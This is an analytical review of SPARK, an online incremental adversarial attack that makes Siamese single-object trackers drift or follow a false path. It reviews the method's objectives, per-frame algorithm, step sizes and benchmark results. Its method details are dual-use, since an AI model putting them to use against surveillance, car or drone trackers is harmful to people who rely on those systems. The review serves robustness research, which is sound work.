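# Online incremental attacks that steer single-object visual trackers along a chosen path

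## How a Siamese tracker follows one object and where an attack enters

Visual object tracking means following one object through a video. Someone draws a box around the object in the first frame, and a program called the tracker outputs a box around it in every later frame. The object can be of any kind, including kinds that weren't in the tracker's training data. Surveillance systems, self-driving cars and drones use trackers. For example, a drone filming a cyclist uses its tracker's boxes to steer.

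An adversarial attack on a tracker adds a small change, the perturbation, to the video's pixels so that the tracker outputs the wrong boxes while a human viewer notices little or nothing. The attacker may only want the tracker to lose the object, or may want the boxes to follow a chosen false path, which could lead the drone somewhere dangerous. Because frames arrive one at a time, an online attack has to alter each frame as it comes in. One way to reduce the computation is to start from the previous frame's perturbation and compute only a correction to it, the incremental perturbation. *SPARK* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to Siamese trackers, partly because they are widely used and partly because nearly all of such a tracker's work happens inside one neural network.

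### One frame, step by step

A Siamese network passes two images through identical layers with identical weights and compares the outputs. *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking* (Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues, 2016) introduced SiamFC, a tracker built on this design, and later Siamese trackers kept its basic layout. One image is the template, a crop of the object from the first frame, resized to 127 by 127 pixels. The other is the search region, a larger crop of the current frame, resized to 255 by 255 pixels.

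The crops include some of the object's surroundings. For a box of width w and height h, SiamFC adds a margin of (w + h)/4 on every side, then scales the image so that the enlarged box has the same area as the template, 127² pixels. For an object 60 pixels wide and 40 high, the margin is 25 pixels, the enlarged box is 110 by 90, and the scale factor is about 1.28. At that scale, a search region of 255 by 255 pixels covers a square of roughly 200 by 200 pixels in the original frame, and the tracker receives no image data from outside it.

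The network converts each crop into a grid of features. In SiamFC the template becomes a grid of 6 by 6 cells and the search region one of 22 by 22, with 128 numbers per cell. The tracker then slides the small grid over the large one and, at each position, multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds up the products. In symbols,

f(z, x) = φ(z) ⋆ φ(x) + b,

where z is the template, x the search region, φ the shared network, ⋆ the sliding comparison (cross-correlation) and b a constant. The result is a 17 by 17 grid of scores, the response map, and a high score marks a place that resembles the template. Neighbouring cells stand for places 8 pixels apart in the resized crop.

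SiamFC finds out where the object is but has to guess its size by trying several rescaled copies of the search region. Li, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *High Performance Visual Tracking With Siamese Region Proposal Network*, removed the guessing with a component from object detection, and the resulting tracker, SiamRPN, ran at 160 frames per second. At each cell of the map it places k anchors, which are boxes of preset sizes and proportions. As Fu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Siamese Object Tracking for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, describe it, the network then splits into two branches:

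- The classification branch gives every anchor two scores, one for "object" and one for "background". A softmax function converts the pair into a probability.
- The regression branch gives every anchor four corrections, for horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. *Self-supervised Object Tracking with Cycle-consistent Siamese Networks* (2020) writes the horizontal one as (x − x_a)/w_a, the distance between the centre of the refined box and that of the anchor, measured in anchor widths.

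With five anchors per cell, a 17 by 17 map would yield 1,445 candidate boxes. The tracker has to pick one, and the highest raw score does not automatically win. SiamRPN first discards candidates far from the centre of the search region. It then re-ranks the rest with a cosine window, a weighting that is highest at the centre and falls off towards the edges, and with a penalty on changes of size and shape. *Hard Negative Samples Emphasis Tracker without Anchors* (2020) gives the penalty as

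exp(k · max(r/r′, r′/r) · max(s/s′, s′/s)),

where r and s are the proportions and the size of the candidate, r′ and s′ those of the previous box, and k here is a tuning constant, unrelated to the number of anchors. (For the factor to shrink as the change grows, k has to be negative.) A candidate twice as large as the last box therefore needs a much better raw score than one of the same size. Finally the tracker removes near-duplicates and blends the winner's size with the previous size, so that the box does not jump.

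*IG-TRACK* (2020) argues that these penalties are left over from SiamFC, which could not estimate width and height, and that SiamRPN does not need them. According to *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2020), most trackers in the family still apply them. They matter to an attacker because a false candidate must rank first after the re-ranking.

SiamRPN++ (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018), the tracker that appears most often in this literature, keeps the scheme but replaces the shallow network (AlexNet) with a much deeper one (ResNet-50). It takes features from three depths of that network, runs a separate pair of branches on each and combines the outputs with learned weights. The full version runs at 35 frames per second, and two lighter versions run at more than 70. In training experiments where every image showed the object exactly in the middle, the deep network learned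 to favour the centre regardless of the object's appearance, and tracking collapsed. Shifting the objects by up to 64 pixels during training fixed this.

### The reported box decides what the tracker sees next

In frame t, the tracker centres its search region on the box it reported in frame t − 1 and uses the size of that box to set the scale of the crop. In the plain design, the four numbers that define this box are the only information passed from one frame to the next. SiamFC, for example, keeps its template fixed and stores no later appearances of the object.

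This arrangement usually corrects small errors. If the box lands ten pixels to the left of the object, the next search region is also ten pixels too far left, but it still contains the object, and the peak of the response map moves right to compensate. A larger error can be permanent. In the example above, the search region extends about 100 pixels from its centre in each direction. Once the box has slid 130 pixels sideways from an object 60 pixels wide, the crop contains no part of the object, and the tracker cannot find it even in a clean frame. The tracker still reports a box, because it always picks the highest-scoring candidate.

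An attacker usually cannot get there in one move. The peak of SiamFC's map can lie at most 8 cells from the centre, which is 64 pixels in the crop and about 50 in the example's original frame. If the object stands still and the box keeps its size, the slide takes at least three frames, and the cosine window penalises such long jumps. But the window favours the centre of the search region regardless of where the object is, so after a successful push it favours the false position over the true one, which helps the attack.

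Guo and colleagues write the tracker as a function of the current frame, the template and the box predicted for the previous frame under attack. Attacking one frame therefore affects the tracker's input for the next. Some trackers complicate this loop by revising their model of the object from their own earlier outputs (template updating) or by searching a wider area when they appear to have lost the object (re-detection).

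The attacker perturbs the frames after the first, and the template normally stays clean. Because only the search region reaches the network, an attacker who knows where the crop will fall can save time by perturbing just that region.

### How this differs from fooling a classifier

Most work on adversarial attacks concerns image classifiers, where the attacker has one picture, a fixed list of possible labels and, in most experiments, as much computing time as the attack needs. Attacks on video classifiers are closer to attacks on trackers, but they can assume that all frames are available and optimize the changes to many frames together.

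In an online attack, the tracker has already processed the earlier frames by the time frame t arrives, so the attacker can no longer change them. Later frames do not exist yet. The perturbation has to work on frame t and should, if possible, remain useful on the next frame, which the attacker can only expect to be similar.

A classifier uses the same categories for every image, so an attacker can prepare one universal perturbation that makes it mislabel many images. A tracker has no categories and looks for whatever someone marked with a box in the first frame. Guo and colleagues argue that this often makes universal perturbations ineffective. Their argument applies to perturbations computed without regard to the object, and does not rule out that one computed from the template could work for a whole video.

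The attack must also be fast, because video at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame for both the attack and the tracker.

### What counts as success

Guo and colleagues define the two kinds of attack formally. Let b_t be the box the tracker reports on the clean frame t, and b_t^a the box it reports on the altered frame.

An **untargeted attack** requires that IoU(b_t^a, b_t) = 0 in every frame. IoU, or overlap, is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so the two boxes must not intersect. The attack makes the tracker drift, and it does not matter where the tracker goes.

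A **targeted attack** requires the centre of b_t^a to equal p_t in every frame t, where p_t is the false path's position in that frame.

In both cases the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that meets the condition. The untargeted definition uses the tracker's own clean output as its reference, not the object's true position. If the tracker had already lost the object, an attack that pushed it back onto the object would therefore count as a success. This case is odd but harmless, because the experiments use a less strict measure than the definitions.

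**Precision** is the share of frames in which the reported centre lies within 20 pixels of the true centre, as marked by human annotators. The **precision drop**, which measures drift, is precision without the attack minus precision under it, in percentage points. For targeted attacks, the **path success rate** is the share of frames in which the reported centre lies within 20 pixels of the false path.

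The fixed limit of 20 pixels ignores the object's size. A box 15 pixels wide that slips 18 pixels sideways no longer touches the object, but precision still counts the frame as correct. A box 200 pixels wide that slips 25 pixels keeps an overlap of 0.78 but counts as a miss. When the false path is close to the object, one reported centre can also satisfy both measures, so a path success rate means little unless the reader knows roughly how far the false path is from the true one.

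Tracking benchmarks also report a "success score", based on the share of frames in which the predicted box's overlap with the annotated box exceeds a threshold. This score measures how well the tracker follows the object and is unrelated to the path success rate.

Two measures describe the size of a perturbation. The **mean absolute perturbation** (MAP) is the average absolute change per pixel and colour channel over all frames. The **maximum bound**, epsilon, is the largest change the attacker allows to any single pixel value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Nakka and Salzmann set it to 8 or 16. The two measures are not interchangeable, because a perturbation that changes one value in a thousand by 16 and leaves the rest unchanged has a maximum of 16 but a MAP of 0.016.

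Five collections of annotated video supply most of the test material:

- **OTB100**, also known as OTB2015, has 100 general-purpose videos. The tracker starts once and gets no help after a loss.
- **VOT2018** has 60 short videos chosen for varied difficulties. Its standard protocol restarts the tracker when it strays too far.
- **UAV123** has 123 videos filmed from drones, with an average length of 915 frames.
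- **LaSOT** has 1,400 videos, of which 280 form the test set.
- **VOT2018-LT** has 35 long videos in which the object may leave the picture or stay hidden for long periods.

On OTB100, one early loss can ruin the rest of the video, but on VOT2018 the tracker restarts after a loss with a fresh box at the true position, and the attacker has to begin again. The number of restarts therefore also indicates how well an attack works. VOT2018's main score, expected average overlap (EAO), combines overlap with the number of failures. Guo and colleagues instead report 20-pixel precision for VOT2018, so their figures are not directly comparable with EAO values from other work. VOT2018-LT uses a different precision measure from the 20-pixel one and reports it with recall and the F-score, which combines the two. For targeted attacks on these long videos, Nakka and Salzmann widen the tolerance around the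 false path to 50 pixels.

### Computing a perturbation from gradients

To compute a perturbation, the attacker needs a number that falls as the attack gets closer to success. For drift, Guo and colleagues take the score of the box that the tracker would have reported on the clean frame and subtract the best score among candidates that do not overlap it. For a false path, they instead subtract the best score among candidates centred on the prescribed position. When the difference is negative, the false candidate scores higher than the true one.

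They state that the difference is negative if and only if the attack succeeds. Success does imply a negative difference, but a negative difference doesn't imply success, because a third candidate, such as one that half overlaps the original box, may still outscore both. Their formula also uses only the scores, while the tracker chooses a candidate after applying the window and the size penalty. The difference is still a workable guide for the search.

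Most attacks considered here are white-box, meaning the attacker has the tracker's network and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker lacks that access. From the gradient, the attacker can determine whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the difference. Three standard methods from image classification use this information in different ways.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and changes every pixel value by the same small amount, epsilon, up or down, whichever lowers the difference. This single step is quick but crude. The gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the original image, so the step may overshoot or move many pixels in the wrong direction.

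The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with a smaller step size, recomputing the gradient each time. After every step, it clips the total change to keep it within the permitted maximum. BIM finds stronger perturbations than FGSM, but the computation it needs grows with the number of steps.

The method of Carlini and Wagner (C&W) minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a term that is low when the attack succeeds. Including the size discourages enlarging the perturbation further once the false candidate outscores the true one.

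Guo and colleagues applied all three to each frame of OTB100 separately and tried to lead an AlexNet-based SiamRPN tracker along false paths.

| Method | Iterations per frame | Path success rate | MAP | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 8.0% | 1.24 | 56 ms |
| BIM | 10 | 69.6% | 5.88 | 326 ms |
| C&W | 10 | 57.7% | 1.31 | 264 ms |

Ordinary attack methods can thus steer a tracker. BIM kept the boxes near the false path in more than two thirds of all frames, but it needed by far the largest perturbation, which Guo and colleagues describe as perceptible in their example. C&W reached most of BIM's success rate with less than a quarter of the average change. Both take far longer than the 33 milliseconds per frame that live video allows, and even FGSM's single step is too slow. Every iteration sends the search region forward through the network and the gradient back again, so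 an attack with ten iterations per frame must run more than ten times slower than the tracker on the same hardware. All three attacks also start from scratch on each frame, although the previous frame was almost the same picture.

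## The SPARK attack and its reuse of earlier perturbations

Before designing SPARK, Guo and colleagues tried computing a perturbation on only some frames and adding it unchanged to the frames in between, the simplest way to avoid generating every frame's perturbation from scratch.

### How long one perturbation keeps working

Guo and colleagues tested SiamRPN-AlexNet on OTB100, using attacks meant to steer the tracker along false paths. They compared computing a new perturbation on every frame with two schedules that require less computation. On the regular schedule, the attacker computes a perturbation on frames 1, 11, 21 and so on, and reuses each one for the next nine frames. On the random schedule, each frame has a one-in-ten chance of getting a new perturbation, and the other frames reuse the most recent one.

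| Schedule | Method | Path success rate | MAP | Iterations per frame | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | BIM | 69.6% | 5.88 | 10 | 326 ms |
| Every frame | C&W | 57.7% | 1.31 | 10 | 264 ms |
| Every tenth frame | BIM | 53.7% | 3.36 | 4.6 | 189.5 ms |
| Every tenth frame | C&W | 23.5% | 1.27 | 4.6 | 121.4 ms |
| Random tenth | BIM | 17.8% | 5.96 | 0.95 | 39.1 ms |
| Random tenth | C&W | 17.5% | 0.26 | 0.94 | 24.8 ms |

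FGSM scored between 6.6% and 8.0% on all three schedules, so it had little effect that could carry over in the first place.

Guo and colleagues infer from the gap between BIM's 53.7% and 17.8% that a perturbation keeps some of its effect for about ten frames, because successive frames look alike. The ages of the reused perturbations fit this explanation. On the regular schedule, a perturbation is never more than nine frames old, and the average age is 4.5 frames. On the random schedule, the intervals between new perturbations vary widely, so the average age is nine frames and about 35% of frames carry a perturbation at least ten frames old. If perturbations lose most of their effect within ten frames, the random schedule should do much worse.

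Ten iterations on every tenth frame would average one iteration per frame, but the reported average for BIM is 4.6. BIM apparently did almost five times as much work as the description implies, since its running time and iteration count are both about 4.8 times those of the random schedule. If it recomputed the perturbation on nearly half of all frames, many of its successes came from fresh perturbations, and 53.7% overstates how well old ones work on later frames.

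The test could also understate the effect of reusing perturbations, because the false paths in these experiments move by 1 to 10 pixels per frame. A perturbation computed for frame 1 directs the tracker to the position prescribed for that frame, but by frame 10 the path may be tens of pixels away. A reused perturbation can therefore miss the path while still pushing the tracker off the object.

Guo and colleagues also examined one video more closely, using BIM to make the tracker report a position at the top left of the scene. They centred the search region on the object's true position in every frame, instead of letting it follow the tracker's output, so that an error in one frame could not affect the next. The reused perturbations then worked only on the frames for which BIM had computed them. Even a fresh perturbation on every frame brought the box within 20 pixels of the chosen position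 only part of the time, with a MAP of around 5.

This evidence comes from one video, but it avoids the complications of the averages and suggests that small changes in the picture are enough to make a perturbation fail. The failed perturbation may still be close to one that works, however. An attacker could compute a complete new perturbation and add it to the old one, but Guo and colleagues reject this because the distortions would accumulate. SPARK, short for "spatial-aware online incremental attack", instead applies the old perturbation and searches for a small correction.

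### The two objectives

SPARK uses the same score differences as the attacks on single frames. Write b* for the box that the tracker would report without a perturbation, y* for the score of that candidate once the perturbation is in place, and y_i for the scores of the other candidates b_i. For an untargeted attack, the quantity to minimise is

f_drift = y* − max { y_i : IoU(b_i, b*) = 0 },

and for a targeted attack it is

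f_path = y* − max { y_i : centre(b_i) = p_t },

where p_t is the position that the false path prescribes for frame t. Suppose that the object's candidate scores 0.95 and the best candidate at the prescribed position scores 0.10. The difference is then 0.85. If the perturbation changes these scores to 0.40 and 0.55, the difference becomes −0.15 and the false candidate is ahead.

The two formulas differ only in the set of rival candidates. For drift, the attacker can promote any candidate that does not touch b*, usually one of hundreds, and the gradient promotes whichever is already strongest. For a false path, the attacker has to promote a candidate at one particular place, even if the image there looks nothing like the template. The exact condition centre(b_i) = p_t would almost never hold, because the regression branch gives boxes fractional coordinates, so an implementation must accept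 the nearest candidates or those within some distance.

Under attack, the box b* may not contain the object. *Spatial-aware Online Adversarial Perturbations Against Visual Object Tracking* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same paper, gives pseudocode for how the attacker obtains b*. The program crops a clean search region around the last box reported under attack and runs the tracker on it. While the crop still contains the object, b* will normally be the object's box. Once the search region has moved off the object, b* is the piece of background that most resembles the template, and SPARK pushes the tracker away from that instead. This still makes sense for a targeted attack, because the prescribed position has to outscore that background candidate. In an untargeted attack, it means that SPARK keeps pushing the box around after the tracker has lost the object.

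### A perturbation built from increments

SPARK optimizes only the incremental perturbation. Write E_t for the full perturbation in frame t and δ_t for the increment. Then

E_t = E_{t−1} + δ_t,

and if the current round of the attack began in frame t₀, with nothing carried over from before,

E_t = δ_{t₀} + … + δ_{t−1} + δ_t.

The earlier increments are fixed by the time frame t arrives, so the attacker can choose only the last term. SPARK looks for the δ_t that minimises

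f(X_t + δ_{t₀} + … + δ_{t−1} + δ_t) + λ‖Γ‖₂,₁,

where X_t is the clean search region, f is one of the two score differences, and Γ is a matrix that holds all the increments of the round side by side. The second term is a penalty meant to keep the increments small and sparse, and its weight λ is 0.00001.

Guo and colleagues define the attack using the largest change to any pixel value as the size of the perturbation, but the formula they minimise does not include this measure. SPARK limits the change through its step size, the number of steps and a clip operation whose numerical limit they do not give.

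For each frame, the program goes through the following steps:

1. It crops the search region around the box that the tracker reported on the previous, perturbed frame.
2. It runs the tracker on the clean crop to obtain b*.
3. If the frame number is divisible by 30, it deletes all stored increments and sets the number of iterations to ten. Otherwise it keeps them and sets the number to two.
4. In each iteration it computes the gradient of the objective and changes every pixel value of the new increment by 0.3, up or down, whichever lowers the objective. The clip operation follows.
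5. It stores the finished increment, adds up all the stored ones, applies the sum to the crop and lets the tracker choose its box.

Guo and colleagues chose rounds of 30 frames because video usually runs at 30 frames per second, so the longer computation happens about once a second. The reset also keeps the sum from growing throughout the video.

The algorithm as printed starts with two iterations in frame 2 and first runs ten iterations in frame 30, so the opening round starts slowly. In frame 2 no pixel value can change by more than 0.6, and the total number of iterations reaches ten only in frame 6. Most OTB100 videos are long enough for this to matter little, but in a short clip the attack would be weak for a large share of the frames.

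### Why the last perturbation is a good place to start

Choosing δ_t is the same as searching for E_t starting from E_{t−1}. Because every step has a fixed size, the starting point determines which perturbations the search can reach. Suppose an effective perturbation raises some pixel value by 1.8. Starting from zero, the search needs six steps of 0.3. If the previous frame's perturbation already raises the value by 1.5, one step is enough. An attack that started from zero and took two steps per frame could change a value by at most 0.6.

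SPARK thus resembles a single 68-step run of BIM in which the picture changes slightly after every second step. This works as long as the picture changes slowly compared with the search. Within a round, each frame also benefits from all the computation spent on the frames before it.

The movement of the search region probably helps too. While the attack is succeeding, the tracker centres each new crop on the false path's last position, and the next position is only 1 to 10 pixels away. The attacker therefore always needs a false peak near the middle of the response map. A perturbation that raised a peak there in the last frame should roughly work in the next one, even when the false path is far from the object. This advantage shrinks if the tracker falls behind the path, because the next prescribed position is then further from the centre of the crop.

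Guo and colleagues support the argument with loss curves from their example video. The search took about seven iterations to converge on frame 41, the first plotted, but only two on each of frames 42 to 49. This is a large reduction, but the curves cover only nine frames of one video and do not show how often two iterations are too few after a sudden movement or a change of scene.

### What the penalty does

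The L2,1 norm of a matrix is the sum of the lengths of groups of its entries, where a group's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Minimising this norm tends to push whole groups to zero, while spreading the remaining change within the other groups adds comparatively little to the sum. The effect therefore depends on how the entries are grouped, which Guo and colleagues do not specify.

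One possibility is that each frame's increment forms a group. The penalty then favours leaving some frames without any correction. The other is that each pixel value forms a group, together with its history over the round. The penalty then favours confining all changes to the same few pixels, frame after frame. A toy case with two pixel values and two frames shows the difference:

| Changes made | Penalty if grouped by frame | Penalty if grouped by pixel value |
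|---|---|---|
| Both values change in the first frame, by 3 and 4 | 5 | 7 |
| One value changes in both frames, by 3 and then 4 | 7 | 5 |

Guo and colleagues describe the increments as sparse in both space and time. Grouping by frame encourages sparsity over time, and grouping by pixel value encourages it over space, so neither grouping directly encourages both.

The choice of grouping also changes how much the penalty affects the objective. A colour crop of 255 by 255 pixels has 195,075 values. If every value moved in the same direction at every step of a full round, the penalty after multiplication by λ would be about 0.09 with grouping by frame and about 8.6 with grouping by pixel value. If the tracker's scores are probabilities, the score difference lies between −1 and 1, so the penalty would be a minor correction with grouping by frame but could dominate the objective with grouping by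 pixel value.

Because SPARK uses only the sign of the gradient, the penalty can alter a step only at pixel values where its gradient is larger than that of the score difference. With grouping by pixel value, the penalty's gradient at any one value is at most 0.00001. With grouping by frame, and with the change spread evenly over the crop, it is about 440 times smaller. The penalty also cannot affect the first step on any frame, because the new increment is still zero and no other value of it would make the penalty lower. On 29 of every 30 frames, the second step is therefore the only one the penalty can influence.

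Sparse increments could arise without any penalty. Two steps of 0.3 in opposite directions cancel out. Near a minimum, the gradient often changes sign from one step to the next, so many pixel values will end the frame with an increment of exactly zero. In the example video, the increments become sparser from frame 41 to frame 49. Either the penalty or a search that has already converged could explain this.

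A run with λ set to zero would show which explanation is right, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports one. The case for carrying perturbations over does not depend on the answer. Without the penalty, and with the whole round in memory, there would be no reason to store the increments separately, because they add up to the last perturbation. Simpler attacks store only that perturbation, as a single image, and start each frame's search from it.

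### Iterations and pixel changes in one round

A full round has one frame with ten iterations and 29 frames with two, so the average is

(10 + 29 × 2) / 30 = 68 / 30 ≈ 2.27 iterations per frame.

Guo and colleagues report an average of 2.25. The small difference arises because the opening round has no frame with ten iterations and most videos end partway through a round. In a 100-frame video, for example, only frames 30, 60 and 90 get ten iterations, so the average is 2.24.

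The same count limits how far one pixel value can move. If all 68 steps went in the same direction, the total change would be

68 × 0.3 = 20.4

before clipping. The relevant scale must be 0 to 255, since a MAP of 5.96, as BIM produced on the random schedule, would be impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 20.4 is large compared with the maximum bounds of 8 and 16 that Nakka and Salzmann use. It would occur only on the last frame of a round, however. If every value moved steadily in one direction, the average over the round would be 11.7.

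SPARK's reported MAP is close to 1, less than a tenth of this extreme, so the steps must cancel each other most of the time. If each step went up or down at random, the average absolute change over a round would be about 1.45. SPARK's average is somewhat smaller, even though its steps follow a gradient. A small minority of pixel values may still move steadily and end up far above the average, but MAP does not measure how many do.

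Ten steps of 0.3, SPARK's step size, can change a value by at most 3, but BIM's average change was 5.88 when it attacked every frame. BIM must have taken steps at least about twice as large as SPARK's. Part of the difference in MAP between the two attacks therefore comes from the step size, not from the reuse of earlier perturbations.

### How many earlier increments help

Guo and colleagues tested how much reusing earlier increments helps the attack. They limited the number of earlier increments in the sum to L, with L set to 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30, and ran each version as a targeted attack on SiamRPN-AlexNet and OTB100. With L = 5, the attack on frame t uses only the five previous increments.

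The path success rate rose with L. MAP also rose, but by less with each additional five increments. The plot axes run from 66% to 78% for success and from 0.6 to 1.1 for MAP. If the curves roughly fill these ranges, the longest memory raises success by about twelve percentage points over the shortest and increases the average perturbation by more than half. MAP would then grow proportionally more than success.

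Guo and colleagues conclude that the history of increments makes the attack more effective while the perturbations stay imperceptible. The rise in success supports the claim about effectiveness, but limiting the memory also limits the size of the perturbation. With L = 5, the large increment from the ten-iteration frame soon drops out of the sum, and the remaining six increments can change a pixel value by at most 3.6, compared with 20.4 at the end of a full round. A longer memory may help because it gives the search a better starting point or because it permits larger changes. Testing a short memory with larger steps would distinguish these explanations, but they did not report such a test. The slowing growth of MAP is also weak evidence for the penalty's effect, since the growth of a sum of random steps slows too.

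The test does not include L = 0, where the attack would start afresh on every frame. BIM, run that way, is a rough substitute. Guo and colleagues gave it a similar iteration schedule on the same tracker and videos, and its path success rate was 38.8%. This was much worse than SPARK's rate even though BIM's average perturbation was larger, so size alone cannot explain SPARK's advantage. The comparison is the paper's best evidence that the starting point matters.

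SPARK's result on this task is uncertain by a few points. The comparison with the three preliminary schedules lists a path success rate of 78.9% at a MAP of 1.04, but the main results list 74.6% at a MAP of 1.36 for the targeted attack. The first pair looks like a copying error, because the main results give the same two numbers for the untargeted attack, where 78.9 is the precision drop. However, the memory plot agrees better with the first pair, because its MAP axis ends at 1.1.

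With either pair, SPARK makes the tracker follow the false path more often than BIM does, even though BIM runs ten fresh iterations on every frame. SPARK's average change is also less than a quarter of BIM's. SPARK took 62.1 ms per frame in this comparison and 41.4 ms in the supplement, while BIM took 326 ms.

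## SPARK's results for chosen paths and for mere drift

On OTB100, SPARK pulled an AlexNet-based tracker off its object in nearly all the frames that the tracker would otherwise get right. When SPARK tried to steer the tracker along a chosen path, it kept the box on that path in about three quarters of the frames. Both attacks were much weaker against a tracker with a deeper network.

### Trackers, rival attacks and false paths

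Guo and colleagues attacked three versions of SiamRPN++, which used AlexNet, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50 as the backbone (the network that turns each crop into features). MobileNetV2, a compact design meant for phones, and ResNet-50 are much deeper than AlexNet and track slightly better. The team tested all three versions on OTB100, which has about 59,000 frames, and VOT2018, which has about 21,000. They also tested the AlexNet version on UAV123 and LaSOT.

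Five other attacks served as baselines. FGSM, BIM and C&W are the single-frame methods described earlier. MI-FGSM adds momentum to BIM, so each step follows an accumulated gradient rather than only the latest one. Wei and colleagues designed the fifth to fool programs that recognise actions in videos. It normally optimizes the whole video at once, which an online attacker can't do, so Guo and colleagues adapted it to compute each frame's perturbation from the previous 30 frames. Its poor results may be due as much to this adaptation as to the original method.

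The single-frame methods got roughly SPARK's schedule of ten iterations on every thirtieth frame and two on the others. This is fairer than giving them ten on every frame, but it puts BIM at a disadvantage because BIM starts from an unaltered frame each time and usually gets only two iterations.

For the targeted attack, the program built each false path by adding a random offset of 1 to 10 pixels to the previous frame's position. Guo and colleagues argue that the irregular shape of these paths often makes them harder to impose than hand-drawn ones.

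### Results on four datasets

The table gives SPARK's results. Its fifth column also gives the drop in precision as a share of the original precision, because a tracker that finds its object in 85.3% of clean frames can lose at most 85.3 points.

| Backbone | Videos | Original precision | Precision drop (points) | Drop as share of original | MAP for drift | Path success | MAP for path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
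| AlexNet | OTB100 | 85.3% | 78.9 | 92% | 1.04 | 74.6% | 1.36 |
| AlexNet | VOT2018 | 65.8% | 61.6 | 94% | 1.03 | 78.9% | 1.38 |
| AlexNet | UAV123 | 76.9% | 43.6 | 57% | 1.13 | 54.8% | 1.06 |
| AlexNet | LaSOT | 43.5% | 38.2 | 88% | 0.93 | 48.9% | 1.09 |
| MobileNetV2 | OTB100 | 86.4% | 54.1 | 63% | 1.66 | 51.4% | 1.65 |
| MobileNetV2 | VOT2018 | 69.3% | 55.5 | 80% | 1.25 | 45.5% | 1.21 |
| ResNet-50 | OTB100 | 87.8% | 29.8 | 34% | 1.67 | 23.8% | 1.70 |
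| ResNet-50 | VOT2018 | 72.8% | 54.3 | 75% | 1.26 | 39.5% | 1.26 |

In all eight rows, the share of precision lost to drift is higher than the path success rate, by between 2 points on UAV123 and 39 on LaSOT. The raw precision drop is lower than path success in three rows (UAV123, LaSOT and AlexNet on VOT2018), but its maximum is also lower. On UAV123, for example, path success is 54.8% out of a possible 100%, while the precision drop is 43.6 points out of a possible 76.9, or 57%.

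The correction is imperfect because path success counts every frame, including those in which the unattacked tracker would have lost its object anyway, while the share counts only the net loss among frames that the tracker would have got right. A better comparison would use only the targeted runs and split their frames into three groups: box on the false path, box still on the object, and box somewhere else. Guo and colleagues don't report the last two. For ResNet-50 on OTB100, the box missed the false path in 76.2% of frames, but the table doesn't show whether, in most of them, the tracker was still following its object or had lost both.

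Against SiamDW, another family of Siamese trackers, SPARK was again better at causing drift than at steering the box along a chosen path, and the gap was wider. Guo and colleagues attacked three versions of SiamDW on OTB100 without changing the attack's settings. Precision fell by 58.1, 74.2 and 70.2 points, or 70%, 91% and 85% of the original values, while path success was only 21.5%, 29.4% and 30.8%. An attacker can therefore make a tracker lose its object almost completely and still have little control over where the box goes.

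In two rows of the table, the AlexNet tracker follows a false path with no object on it more reliably than it follows the real object. Without an attack, it stays within 20 pixels of the object in 65.8% of VOT2018's frames. Under attack, it stays within 20 pixels of the false path in 78.9%. On LaSOT the figures are 43.5% and 48.9%. Real objects turn, go behind other things and change in appearance, and the tracker has to match them against a template from the first frame. SPARK can create a new match at the prescribed position in every frame, and that position never moves far between frames.

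### Do deeper networks resist the attack?

Guo and colleagues conclude that deeper models are generally harder to attack. SPARK's results on OTB100 support this, since the average pixel change was about 60% larger for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet, yet the precision drop was less than half as large. The difference between the models is much smaller on VOT2018, where ResNet-50 still lost 75% of its precision with a smaller perturbation than on OTB100. The organisers of VOT2018 chose its videos for their difficulty, so the object's candidate probably scores closer to the other candidates even before the attack.

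The baselines are weaker evidence for the conclusion because their settings seem to differ between networks. FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount, so its MAP should be close to its step size. On OTB100 and VOT2018, its MAP was 1.24 for AlexNet and about 1.0 for the other two networks. BIM's MAP for drift on OTB100 was 2.17 for AlexNet but 1.07 for MobileNetV2. BIM reduced precision by 72.1 points for AlexNet and 37.8 for MobileNetV2, and part of that difference may come from the perturbation being about half as large.

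In an earlier version of the paper, which uses only OTB100 and VOT2018, the deeper networks look much less resistant. Guo and colleagues call the attack OIA there and give its step size as 1, instead of the published version's 0.3. The next table compares the two versions.

| Backbone and videos | Drop at MAP, step 0.3 | Drop at MAP, step 1 | Path success at MAP, step 0.3 | Path success at MAP, step 1 |
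|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, OTB100 | 54.1 at 1.66 | 81.8 at 2.20 | 51.4% at 1.65 | 75.4% at 3.22 |
| MobileNetV2, VOT2018 | 55.5 at 1.25 | 66.4 at 2.14 | 45.5% at 1.21 | 79.0% at 3.16 |
| ResNet-50, OTB100 | 29.8 at 1.67 | 70.1 at 2.50 | 23.8% at 1.70 | 40.0% at 3.42 |
| ResNet-50, VOT2018 | 54.3 at 1.26 | 64.7 at 2.32 | 39.5% at 1.26 | 43.2% at 3.35 |

With the larger steps, MobileNetV2 was about as vulnerable as AlexNet. ResNet-50 lost 80% of its precision on OTB100, compared with 34% with the smaller steps, though the average change grew by only half. Its resistance to drift therefore depended heavily on the attacker's settings, but its resistance to steering depended on them less. Doubling the average change on OTB100 raised path success only to 40.0%, and on VOT2018 a perturbation more than two and a half times as large raised it by less than four points.

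### The size of the perturbation

With AlexNet, the average perturbation was 31% larger for chosen paths than for drift on OTB100, 34% larger on VOT2018 and 17% larger on LaSOT. Larger perturbations might be expected for paths, since the attacker has far fewer candidates to choose from. In the other five rows of the main table, the two values are within about 6% of each other, and on UAV123 the path attack used slightly smaller perturbations.

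Steering can require more change than causing drift on deeper networks as well as on AlexNet. In the earlier version, which used steps of 1, the path attack needed between 37% and 48% more average change than the drift attack on both of the deeper networks. This difference disappeared in the published version, which reported smaller steps.

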